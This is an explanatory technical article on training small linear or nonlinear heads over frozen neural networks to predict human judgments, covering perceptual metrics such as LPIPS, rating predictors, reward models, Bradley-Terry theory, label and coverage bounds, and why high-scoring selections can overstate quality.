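# How well small readouts of frozen neural networks model human judgment

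## What it means to put a small trained head on a frozen network

A pretrained neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that engineers have already set by training it on a general task, such as naming the objects in photographs or predicting the next word of a text. As it turns an input into an output, the network computes long vectors of intermediate numbers. These vectors are useful for other tasks too, including predicting human judgments, such as which of two pictures looks more like a third, how beautiful a photograph is, or which of two answers a reader would prefer. The method that needs the least computation leaves the network unchanged and trains only a tiny model on its vectors, using judgments collected from people. Developers then use the resulting scores where asking a person each time would be too slow, for instance to compare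 image-processing methods or to train chatbots.

### What training changes and what it leaves alone

A deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by matrices of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. A layer's outputs for a given input are called its activations, and the vector of these activations is the input's representation, or embedding. The large network that supplies this vector is the backbone. It is frozen if its weights stay the same while the small head learns from the human judgments.

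A frozen backbone always yields the same vector for the same input, so a researcher can run it once per input and store the results. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, stored vectors of 2,048 numbers for 500 answers to each of 2,000 test prompts. A newly trained model can then typically score all one million answers in less than a minute.

The small trained model on top is the head. The simplest head is a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the representation h by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a learned constant b: s = w·h + b. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced such probes as a tool for looking inside networks. They found that probes separated the classes better when they read deeper layers, so the choice of layer matters. A probe on a vector of 5,120 numbers, the width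 of the language model Mistral-Small-24B, has 5,121 numbers to learn, but a probe can use far fewer. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, applied that model's own output layer to the activations at each of its 40 layers to get one provisional verdict per layer, then trained a probe on those 40 values. This probe has 41 trained numbers, and the frozen network beneath it has 23.6 billion.

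A small multilayer head is one step up from a linear probe. It puts one or two hidden layers between the representation and the score, so it can fit nonlinear relationships that a linear probe can't. A typical head in Sun and colleagues' work takes in 2,048 numbers, has hidden layers of 256 units, and contains just under 600,000 weights, most of them in the first matrix (2,048 × 256 = 524,288). The added capacity also makes it easier to memorize labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomized labels, which a probe can get right only by memorizing. Nonlinear probes did comparatively well on them and linear probes did badly, so a high score from a nonlinear head is weaker evidence about the representation than a high score from a linear probe.

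Fine-tuning changes the backbone too. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, all 175 billion of them in the language model GPT-3. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common variant that trains fewer weights. It freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA is added to W (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). The rank is the inner dimension that A and B share. GPT-3's layers are 12,288 numbers wide, so one square matrix holds about 151 million weights, while a rank-1 update to it needs 2 × 12,288 = 24,576. Updating two matrices in each of 96 layers takes 4.7 million trained weights at rank 1 and 37.7 million at rank 8. Higher ranks can require far more. For the 8-billion-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports 3 million trained weights at rank 1 and 0.70 billion at rank 256.

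LoRA counts as fine-tuning if the question is what an unchanged representation contains. Papers on LoRA call the original matrices W frozen because training doesn't change them, but the adapted network computes with W + BA, where BA is learned. This changes the representation of an input, so vectors stored from the original network are out of date.

### Three families of scorer

A perceptual metric takes two images and returns a number for how different they look to people. Comparing pixels works badly for this because blurring an image changes how it looks a lot but changes its pixels relatively little. A metric built on a backbone runs both images through the network and measures the distance between their representations, and the head sets the weight of each entry in that distance. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018)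 introduced the best-known example, LPIPS. Its frozen version learns 1,472 weights on an image classifier called VGG. Another version, also called LPIPS, fine-tunes the classifier as well.

A rating predictor takes a single image and estimates the average rating people would give it for beauty, quality or the feeling it arouses. The head is usually an ordinary regression, which learns the weights that bring w·h + b as close as possible to the mean of the collected ratings. The mean doesn't show how much raters disagree. A photograph that everybody rates 5 has the same target as one that half the raters give 1 and the other half give 9, although people respond to the two differently.

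A reward model scores outputs, most often a language model's answers, so that higher scores predict human preference. Developers use it to pick among answers or to train the model that writes them. They usually build one by replacing a language model's word-predicting last layer with a linear layer that outputs a single score, then training the whole network. A linear last layer is therefore not evidence that the rest of the network was frozen. Lighter reward models train only a small head on a frozen network. Some read a language model's activations while it processes the answer, as Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe does, and others take a stored text embedding as input. Sun and colleagues trained and evaluated a multilayer head on stored embeddings in 28 seconds on a CPU, compared with 4,755 seconds on a GPU for a two-billion-parameter language model with LoRA. Their preference labels came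 from another reward model instead of human annotators.

### From two scores to a preference

Suppose a backbone turns answer A into the representation (0.8, 0.1) and answer B into (0.3, 0.6), and a linear probe has the weights (2, 1). Then A scores 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.7 and B scores 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.2. To get from scores to a prediction about people, reward models commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A is a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

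P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.7 − 1.2)) ≈ 0.62.

Only the difference counts. Scores of 11.7 and 11.2 would give the same 0.62, so a reward model's score has no natural zero.

Training uses the same formula. If the rater preferred A, training moves the weights along the difference between the two representations, (0.5, −0.5), in proportion to the 0.38 probability that the probe gave to the wrong answer. With a step size of 1, the weights become about (2.19, 0.81), the gap between the scores grows to 0.69, and the predicted chance for A rises to 0.67. Only these two weights change when the backbone is frozen, whereas fine-tuning would also change the representations (0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6).

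### Measuring agreement with people

The standard test for comparisons is the two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), in which a rater picks which of two items is closer to a reference, or which is better. A scorer's accuracy is the share of cases in which it favours the item the rater picked, and guessing gives 50% on average. Zhang and colleagues showed people a small image patch and two distorted copies of it. Raters spent about three seconds on each choice, and five raters judged each test example. The scorer's accuracy on an example is the share of raters it agrees with, so if it agrees with four of the five, it scores 80% on that example.

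Since raters disagree, no scorer can reach 100%, and the question is what to compare its accuracy with. Say a share p of people choose one side. A randomly drawn person is on that side with probability p and then matches a second person with probability p; with probability 1 − p the first person is on the other side and matches with probability 1 − p. The expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)². If four in five agree, that comes to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. (The formula treats four-fifths as the share among people at large. Two different people drawn from one actual panel of five that split four to one match only 60% of the time.)

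The noise ceiling is the best score a model can be expected to reach given how much raters disagree. It is higher than this human-to-human figure, which researchers often plot as the ceiling, because a scorer that always chose the majority side would earn 0.80 in the same example. Zhang and colleagues report human consistency of 73.9% across their six test sets. Five raters can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and with any mix of those splits that averages 73.9%, a scorer that always chose the majority side would earn between 78% and 84%. On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons between chatbot answers, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a probe on frozen activations matched the labels 75.6% of the time, while people matched each other 64.6% of the time. They conclude that agreement between annotators estimates the noise in the labels and does not cap the accuracy a model can reach against them.

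The usual measure for ratings is correlation with the mean rating. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between predicted and actual ratings is to a straight line, while Spearman correlation depends only on how well the two orderings agree. A predictor that gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 to photographs with mean ratings of 4, 5 and 6 has a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.92. These correlations also have a noise ceiling, because an average over few raters is unreliable. Researchers can estimate how unreliable it is by splitting the raters into two groups and correlating the groups' means.

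All of these figures describe items that nobody chose with the score in mind. In use, somebody usually selects or changes items to move the score. An attacker may compute an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input that is too small for people to notice or care about but moves the score a lot. A developer may generate N candidates and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection), or train a generator to score higher, often with a KL penalty, a term that lowers the training objective as the generator moves away from its starting distribution. Over-optimization is the point at which the score keeps rising but the quality it stood for has stopped rising or begun to fall.

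### Decoding, influence and use

Larger claims about the backbone need more evidence than a head that predicts human judgment well. Suppose a developer prompts a language model to compare two answers and name the better one (an LLM judge), and a probe reads the same model's activations to predict which answer people preferred. The decoding claim is that human preference can be predicted from the activations. The influence claim is that changing the activations changes the model's verdict. The use claim is that the computation that produced the verdict relied on that information. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested LLM judges with probes and with direct edits to their activations, and they claim decoding and influence but leave use open.

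The evidence that a probe can decode a feature is its accuracy on items it never saw in training. High accuracy shows that something predictive is present in an easily readable form, but it may not be the intended feature. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Levinstein and Herrmann's worry that a probe may track another feature that happened to correlate with the intended one in the training set. For preferences, the obvious candidates are surface cues such as an answer's length or position, which can predict the label without being what the judgment is about. Low accuracy does little to show that a feature is absent, because another kind of probe may detect it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes.

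Decoding a property from a network's activations also doesn't show that the network uses it. Activations can carry what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later layer uses. Belinkov describes a fairly direct test by Elazar and colleagues, who erased grammatical properties from a language model's representations by repeatedly training linear probes and projecting out the direction each one found. Removing a property that probes could decode well did not necessarily do much damage to the model's word prediction.

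Researchers test influence by editing activations while the network runs. They add a vector (steering), remove a direction (ablation), or copy in activations from a run on another input (patching). The directions that best predict a concept are often poor ones for changing behaviour. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to directions where changes affect the network's behaviour. This improved steering by a median of 118% in Gemma models and 17% in Llama models, while the probes largely kept their ability to detect the concept. An ordinary probe therefore relies partly on directions that predict the concept but have almost no effect on behaviour. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse, edits that induce a task even though applying the model's own output layer to the activations reveals no trace of it. A trained probe might have found a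 trace, so this is weaker evidence against decoding than the title suggests.

A successful edit to a signal does not prove that the model normally uses that signal. This matters for steerability, which *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on models that control robots, defines as whether the model uses a signal for its decisions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a toy network, whose numbers *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) restates. The network writes its input x into the state (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second coordinate plus the third. An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and output 1, and an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and output 3. In normal running, only the third coordinate affects the output, because the output doesn't depend on the first and the second is always 0. Patching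 from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0) leaves the third coordinate unchanged and makes the state (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 3, as if the input had been changed to 3, but the edit produces this change through the second coordinate, which the network never uses to carry the input in ordinary runs.

Someone who only wants a score needs only decoding. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found the properties unrelated across judges. In 39 judges, how early in the network an edit could flip the verdict had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a probe improved on that verdict.

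## Theory: what a linear score can learn and why it can fail under pressure

The worked example above updated a probe's two weights after one comparison. Training repeats this update over many comparisons until the weights settle. When the backbone is frozen and the head is linear, a little calculus shows where the weights settle and which errors more training can't remove.

Write φ(x) for the representation of an item x and s(x) = w·φ(x) for its score, leaving out the constant b, since only differences count. If a rater preferred x to y, let d = φ(x) − φ(y) be the pair's difference vector. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probe gives the rater's choice the probability σ(w·d), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The training loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

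L(w) = average of log(1 + e^(−w·d)).

A perceptual metric fits the same notation if φ(x) lists the squared differences between an image's representation and the reference's, and the score is minus their weighted sum.

### The comparisons fix the weights

The second derivative of log(1 + e^−z) is σ(z)σ(−z), which is always positive, so the function is convex: its graph curves upwards everywhere. Since w·d is linear in w, each pair's loss is convex in w, and so is the average loss. Any local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so training can't get stuck in a worse one.

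The loss may still lack a single best w. If no pair differs along some direction, moving w in that direction leaves the loss unchanged. And if some w orders every training pair correctly, doubling it lowers the loss further, so there is no minimum. This easily happens when the representation has more entries than there are pairs. Adding a quadratic penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² solves both problems, because the total then curves upwards by at least λ in every direction and has exactly one minimizer. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear heads on a frozen vision-language model and shows that gradient descent with a small enough step reaches the minimizer from any starting point. Fine-tuning has no such guarantee, because φ also changes during training.

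At the minimizer the gradient is zero. The derivative of log(1 + e^−z) is −σ(−z), which gives

λw = average of σ(−w·d) d.

The factor σ(−w·d) is again the probability that the probe gives to the rejected item. So w is 1/λ times the average of the difference vectors, each weighted by this probability. The weight falls from nearly 1 for a badly misordered pair to nearly 0 for a pair ordered correctly by a wide margin.

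Suppose a representation has one entry for accuracy and one for length, and λ = 0.1. If every preferred answer is one unit more accurate than its rival and equally long, all difference vectors are (1, 0) and the condition gives w ≈ (1.63, 0). If every preferred answer is also one unit longer, the vectors are (1, 1) and w ≈ (1.06, 1.06). An even mixture of the two gives w ≈ (1.49, 0.57). In all three cases the raters preferred the more accurate answer, and only the choice of pairs differed. Yet the probe trained on the (1, 1) pairs would score an answer that is one unit less accurate above its rival if it were more than one unit longer.

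Li and colleagues observed this in practice when two heads trained on different comparisons tied on a benchmark but differed at spotting hallucinations. They also give an idealized example of how the choice of rejected items affects what a scorer learns. Suppose a developer trains a scorer to prefer an image's own caption to captions of other images. The best possible score measures how well a caption's topic fits the image, so it gives correct and incorrect captions on the same topic equal scores. Suppose instead that each rejected caption is an edited copy of the original, with its correctness flipped. If a share η of the originals is correct, the best possible score is higher for correct captions than for incorrect ones by log(η/(1 − η)), which is about 2.2 for η = 0.9. The example allows any score function, so a linear head may do worse.

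How pairs are sampled also affects the size of score gaps. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses the common practice of generating N answers and labelling the best one as preferred. If the rejected answer is drawn independently and there are very many possible answers, the paper's result reduces to a formula in which an answer better than a share F of all answers gets the score (N − 1) log F, plus a constant. The gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median is then 0.59 for N = 2, which gives the better answer a 64% chance of being preferred under Bradley-Terry. For N = 8 the gap is 4.1, and the chance is 98%. The ranking is correct in both cases, but the apparent confidence depends on N.

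However, developers usually train with AdamW, which can move the stopping point because it rescales the updates to each weight. In a one-weight example by Li and colleagues, with λ = 1, plain gradient descent stops at 0.40, while an AdamW-style update with a fixed rescaling factor of 4 stops at 1.04. The effect was small in practice. None of their changes to the optimizer settings, the loss or the number of training steps moved benchmark accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

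### What more labels can and cannot repair

A trained probe's error has two parts. One is the gap between people's real preferences and the best linear function of φ, and it would remain even with unlimited labels. The other is the gap between that best linear function and the one the probe learned from a limited sample.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe what Bradley-Terry training would learn from unlimited labels. It would find the score whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) and averaged over pairs in proportion to how often they occur in the data. To test this, they trained a small two-layer network, with no frozen part, on simulated choices. When the choices followed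 a Bradley-Terry model, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When the choices did not follow such a model, the same increase cut the error only from 10.2 to 6.6 points.

Flawed features also leave an error that more labels don't remove. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that computes its features from an imperfect model of a hidden state. The learner's error bound has one term that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and another that depends on how inaccurate the features are. The error splits the same way for a frozen image or language network, though the paper doesn't study one.

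The standard result on the effect of too few labels comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is linear, w*·φ(x), on known and fixed features. Let k be the number of entries in φ, n the number of pairs, ŵ the learned weights, and Σ the average of the matrices ddᵀ over the pairs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

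√[(ŵ − w*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(ŵ − w*)] ≤ C √[(k + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²].

C is an unspecified constant, B limits the length of w, and λ is a small positive number chosen for the analysis. Because C is unknown, we can use the bound to see how error scales, but not to calculate how many labels a probe needs. Ignoring the λ and δ terms, the bound is proportional to √(k/n), so using four times as many pairs halves it. A representation with twice as many entries needs twice as many pairs for the same guarantee. All else equal, a probe on 5,120 activations therefore needs about 125 times as many pairs as Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe, which has 41 trained numbers.

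The bound also contains the factor 1/γ, where γ reflects how little a label reveals when its outcome is nearly certain. If no representation is longer than L, then γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), so 1/γ is about 5 for LB = 1 and about 150 for LB = 5. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as larger scores become possible, although actual errors may grow more slowly.

The bound accounts for coverage through Σ. Its left side weights an error in w by how much the training pairs vary in that direction. If their variance along one direction is a hundredth of that along another, the bound allows an error ten times as large along the first. The probe can then badly mispredict a new pair that differs mainly in the low-variance direction, even if it does well on held-out pairs from the original source. Li, Yang and Wang (2023) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the convergence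 of Zhu and colleagues' method relies on an implicit assumption of sufficient coverage.

Pukdee and colleagues measured coverage on real data. They trained linear heads on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets, and tested all the heads on pairs from one of them, UltraFeedback. The test labels came from another reward model, not from people. They call connectivity high when the training pairs vary in all the directions that matter for the test pairs. The margin is the typical gap between the two scores in a pair.

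| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity both emphasize safety, and heads trained on them performed worst, even though their margins are larger than SHP's. Connectivity alone doesn't explain the ranking, since UltraFeedback produced better heads than SHP despite its lower connectivity, and PKU-SafeRLHF produced slightly better heads than HH-RLHF. Four datasets are also too few to separate the effect of connectivity from other differences between them.

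In the worst case, no learning method can overcome poor coverage. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for some feature maps, every method loses at least on the order of Λ√(k/n) in reward on some problem, where Λ is large when the comparisons cover the best answers poorly. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) derives another lower bound, also in terms of coverage and dimension, for every method that learns only from preferences between outputs of one fixed base model.

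When raters give each answer a number, a developer can fit either the numbers or their differences. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, show that neither method is always better for a linear score. Taking differences cancels anything that raises or lowers the numbers for all answers to a prompt together, such as an easy question. But it discards information, which is a disadvantage when answers to the same prompt rarely differ in the respect that matters. They compared both methods on frozen representations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with numbers from three reward models and squared error instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. With at least 64 labelled answers per prompt, the heads trained on differences chose better answers than those trained on the numbers. At 512 labels, their shortfall from the best available answer was 10% to 24% smaller.

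A large number of labels can also contain little information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a rater's log odds of choosing the better answer as the true difference between the answers, δ, multiplied by an attention factor, β. Under this model, any method needs at least 3.24/(βδ)² labels to identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error. That is 81 labels if βδ is 0.2, which corresponds to a 55–45 split between raters, and 8,100 if inattention reduces βδ to 0.02. Raters may split evenly because the answers are equally good or because the raters missed a serious flaw in one of them, and collecting more labels of the same kind can't distinguish these cases.

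### One score per item rules out cycles

A researcher can train a linear probe on differences between representations, or train it to label each item alone as preferred or rejected. These look like different theories of preference, in which people either compare two items or value each separately. But

w·(φ(x) − φ(y)) = w·φ(x) − w·φ(y) = s(x) − s(y),

so a probe on differences computes one score for each item and subtracts. The two procedures search the same set of functions and can only differ in which member they pick.

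*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects its earlier versions, which took a large accuracy gap between a difference probe and a single-reply probe as evidence that a language model represents preference as a relation between replies. With the evaluation errors fixed, the difference probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs and the single-reply probe in 60.8%, both on the frozen model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Even a large gap would not have been evidence for this, since both probes score each reply separately.

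Such a score can't represent a cycle. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the scores would have to satisfy s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A), which is impossible. This holds for every model that gives each item a single number, including nonlinear heads and fine-tuned reward models. Representing a cycle requires a function of both items together. Kirin trained a small nonlinear network of that kind and got 65.6%, against 64.9% for a nonlinear network that scored each reply separately. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, so it is unclear whether reading the replies together helps.

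Fitting the strength of preferences is harder than fitting their order. Xing uses the fact that a Bradley-Terry score can match a set of choice probabilities only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In one of Xing's examples, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majorities consistently rank A first, B second and C last. But the log odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A are 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, and the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A. This happens because B's large win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it, so collecting more labels would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

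Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two language models. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds between models, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The best scalar score lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. That loss is small for ranking whole models, but because the votes pool many people and prompts, the result doesn't show how common cycles are among answers to a single prompt.

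### Small input changes can add up

All of these limits apply even without an attacker. To see what an adversarial perturbation adds, consider a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Suppose the score's gradient with respect to these values has a mean absolute size of 0.001, so that changing one of them has almost no effect. An attacker who moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the score gets a first-order shift of

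150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.2.

Under Bradley-Terry, a shift of 1.2 turns an even choice into a predicted preference of about 77%. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less, because most of its effects cancel. If every gradient has size 0.001 and each value moves up or down at random, the typical shift is about 0.003. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a particular scorer. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over the change, an assumption that has to be tested with attacks on real scorers.

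The score's sensitivity to pixel changes depends on both the backbone and the head. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to the pixels. The score's gradient is then Jᵀw, so the backbone determines how much a pixel change moves each entry of the representation, and the head weights those movements. Scaling w down shrinks the resulting shift in score, but it also shrinks the gaps between the scores of unaltered images by the same factor, so it does not make a ranking harder to reverse.

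A different w can help if some entries that predict quality are more stable than others. Suppose two entries predict quality equally well, but one moves ten times as far as the other under small pixel changes. A head that uses only the stable entry would be much harder to attack. Ordinary training doesn't favor this head, because w is an average of differences between training items, and those items don't normally include perturbed copies. If every entry that predicts quality is unstable, no linear head can be both accurate and robust.

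### Picking the highest score selects for error

A score can also fail when nobody alters an item. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we could select the best of 16 candidates perfectly, its expected quality would be 1.77. The scores have standard deviation √2, so the top score averages 1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to that score on average, so the chosen candidate's expected quality is 1.25. Selection still helps, but the top score overstates the candidate's quality by a factor of two on average.

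When errors are normally distributed, picking the top-scoring candidate never leads to over-optimization as defined earlier, because the candidate's expected quality is always half its score and so keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. With 10,000 candidates, the expected top score is about 5.4 and the expected quality is about 2.7.

With heavy-tailed errors, however, the expected quality of the top-scoring candidate can first rise with the number of candidates, N, and then fall, even as its score keeps growing. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t falls only as 1/t². The largest error among N candidates is then typically about √N, which is 4 for 16 candidates and 100 for 10,000, while the highest true quality among 10,000 candidates is only about 3.9. With that many candidates, the top-scoring one is almost always the one with the largest error. Because error and quality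 are independent here, its expected quality falls back towards 0, the average of a random pick. This too is an illustration, and whether real scorers have such tails is an empirical question.

Uneven coverage can do similar damage without heavy tails, because the error is largest for kinds of items that are rare in the training data. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which choosing the one with the highest learned score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for any number of comparisons n above one. They fix this by using the matrix Σ to estimate each score's uncertainty and lowering the score in proportion, so an answer unlike the training data needs a higher score to be chosen. The loss in their problem then shrinks like 1/√n.

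A linear head on a frozen backbone makes this correction easy to compute, because Σ describes the uncertainty in all of the head's trained weights. Zhu and colleagues note that the algorithm may not carry over directly to a reward model that is itself a neural network. They suggest that regularization such as a KL penalty works similarly, by keeping the outputs near the region the data cover.

### Head or backbone

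Every head gives the same score to two items with the same representation. If a good answer and a convincing fake share one vector φ, no choice of labels can make their scores differ, and only a different representation can separate them. By contrast, better comparisons alone would fix the head that learned to reward length from (1, 1) pairs, because its backbone already had a separate entry for accuracy.

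Many cases lie between these, and a nonlinear head or a different layer can help. On the same 512 summary features of the frozen model's activations, Kirin's nonlinear single-reply network was 2.3 points more accurate than a linear probe. The choice of layer can matter more. Li and colleagues moved the linear head of a frozen 4-billion-parameter vision-language model from the last layer to one six layers below, where the model already held information that a linear head could not use as well from the last layer. This gained 5.8 points on the part of a benchmark closest to their training task.

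A developer can narrow down the cause of errors by changing one thing at a time. If accuracy on the intended items rises with more labels, the head had too few. If it levels off, the developer can try a nonlinear head or another layer to see whether the backbone holds information that the probe missed. Errors that remain may come from the backbone, but they may also reflect disagreement between raters or preferences that no single score can represent. Fine-tuning doesn't remove either of these last two causes. It can separate items that the frozen backbone fails to distinguish and reduce the sensitivity in J, but it also changes φ for inputs that the new labels don't cover and may distort useful features there.

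## Agreement studies: how similar two images look

Image similarity is a convenient first test of a frozen backbone because the distance between two images' representations can serve as a prediction of how similar people will find them, without a trained head. Researchers can compare that distance with human judgments, then train a head and measure how much it improves the agreement.

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016), in *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, did this with 120 photographs of animals. Ten people rated the similarity of each of the 7,140 possible pairs on a scale from 0 to 10. The representations came from three frozen image classifiers. The simplest predictor, the inner product of a pair's two vectors, explained 32% to 43% of the variance in the average ratings. The researchers then gave each entry of the representation its own weight:

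s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk,

where f_ik is entry k of image i's vector. The score is linear in the weights, so they could fit them by ridge regression, which is least squares with a quadratic penalty. In cross-validation the reweighted features explained 69% to 84% of the variance. VGG did best both times, rising from 43% to 84%. When the researchers shuffled the vectors between images and fitted the weights again, they explained less than 1%, so the gain doesn't come merely from having thousands of weights to adjust.

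People's ratings sort the animal photographs into broad groups. The unweighted features lost most of these divisions, and reweighting restored them. However, a classifier that had to name the species in a separate set of photographs scored 0.94 with the original VGG features and only 0.89 with a reweighted version. The ratings covered only animals, and Peterson and colleagues left open whether such weights would work for other images.

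### LPIPS and its dataset

Zhang and colleagues studied distorted copies of the same picture rather than pictures of different things. Their dataset, BAPPS, contains 484,000 two-alternative forced choices on 64 × 64 pixel patches. About 350,000 of these concern artificial distortions, such as noise, blur, compression and the artefacts of 96 small neural networks. The other 134,000 concern the outputs of real algorithms that enlarge images, deblur video, add colour or generate intermediate video frames. The training data include only the artificial distortions, so the outputs of the real algorithms test transfer to unfamiliar distortions.

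LPIPS reads several layers of the network, five in the case of VGG. Each position in a layer has a vector of activations, one per channel, which LPIPS scales to length one. It then subtracts one patch's vector from the other's, multiplies each channel by a weight, squares the results and adds them up. Averaging over positions and summing over layers gives the distance:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ^l_hw − ŷ^l_0hw)‖².

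Here ŷ and ŷ₀ are the scaled vectors of the two patches, H_l and W_l are the height and width of layer l, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If every weight is 1, the formula is equivalent to cosine distance. VGG's five layers have 1,472 channels in total, which is why there are 1,472 weights. During training, a small extra network predicts a preference from the distances of the two distorted patches. Zhang and colleagues don't allow negative weights, because a larger difference in a channel should never reduce the distance between two images. On AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier, about half of the weights were exactly zero after training.

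Besides the frozen variant with linear weights and the fine-tuned one, Zhang and colleagues trained a third, starting from random weights. SSIM, in the first row below, is a widely used formula that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images without a neural network.

| Scorer | Artificial distortions | Real algorithms | Mean of all six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
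| Untrained network | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| VGG, frozen, no weights learned | 75.7% | 62.6% | 67.0% |
| VGG, frozen, linear weights | 79.4% | 64.1% | 69.2% |
| VGG, fine-tuned | 81.4% | 64.0% | 69.8% |
| VGG, from scratch | 80.8% | 64.6% | 70.0% |
| AlexNet, frozen, no weights learned | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| AlexNet, frozen, linear weights | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| AlexNet, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 64.3% | 69.7% |
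| AlexNet, from scratch | 80.2% | 65.2% | 70.2% |
| One person against another | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

SSIM scores 10.8 points below human consistency. Unweighted frozen features, which score between 67.0% and 68.9%, close 36% to 54% of that gap, and adding linear weights closes 56% to 64%. But the noise ceiling is higher than human consistency. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) lists the score a metric would get on each test set by always agreeing with the majority of human raters, and these scores average 80.1%. Unweighted features close 23% to 34% of the gap between SSIM and this ceiling, and linear weights close 36% to 41%. The 2018 scores therefore left a lot of room for improvement, even though they looked close to human.

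On the real algorithms, linear weights added 1.1 points for SqueezeNet (a third, very small classifier), 0.3 for AlexNet and 1.5 for VGG. Eleven of the twelve combinations of network and algorithm type improved. Fine-tuning beat the linear weights on the artificial distortions but did worse on the real algorithms with all three networks, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. Compared with unweighted features, fine-tuning hurt only AlexNet, which fell from 65.0% to 64.3%, and helped the other two. Zhang and colleagues describe fine-tuning as lowering transfer, which is true for all three networks only in comparison with the linear weights. The result is therefore weaker than it is usually said to be. Training 1,472 weights was at least as good as training millions when the images changed, but fine-tuning wasn't generally harmful.

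### How much of this is due to pretraining?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that perceptual similarity emerges from any training that makes a network good at predicting important structure in the world. In support of this, the untrained network scored barely above SSIM, while networks trained without any human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, scored between 67.2% and 68.4%.

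Pretraining isn't the only way to get a good metric, however. The scratch variants had no pretraining and learned from only about 300,000 judgments, but they did about as well as the frozen networks with linear weights, including on the outputs of real algorithms. Here, pretraining reduces the number of labels and the amount of training needed.

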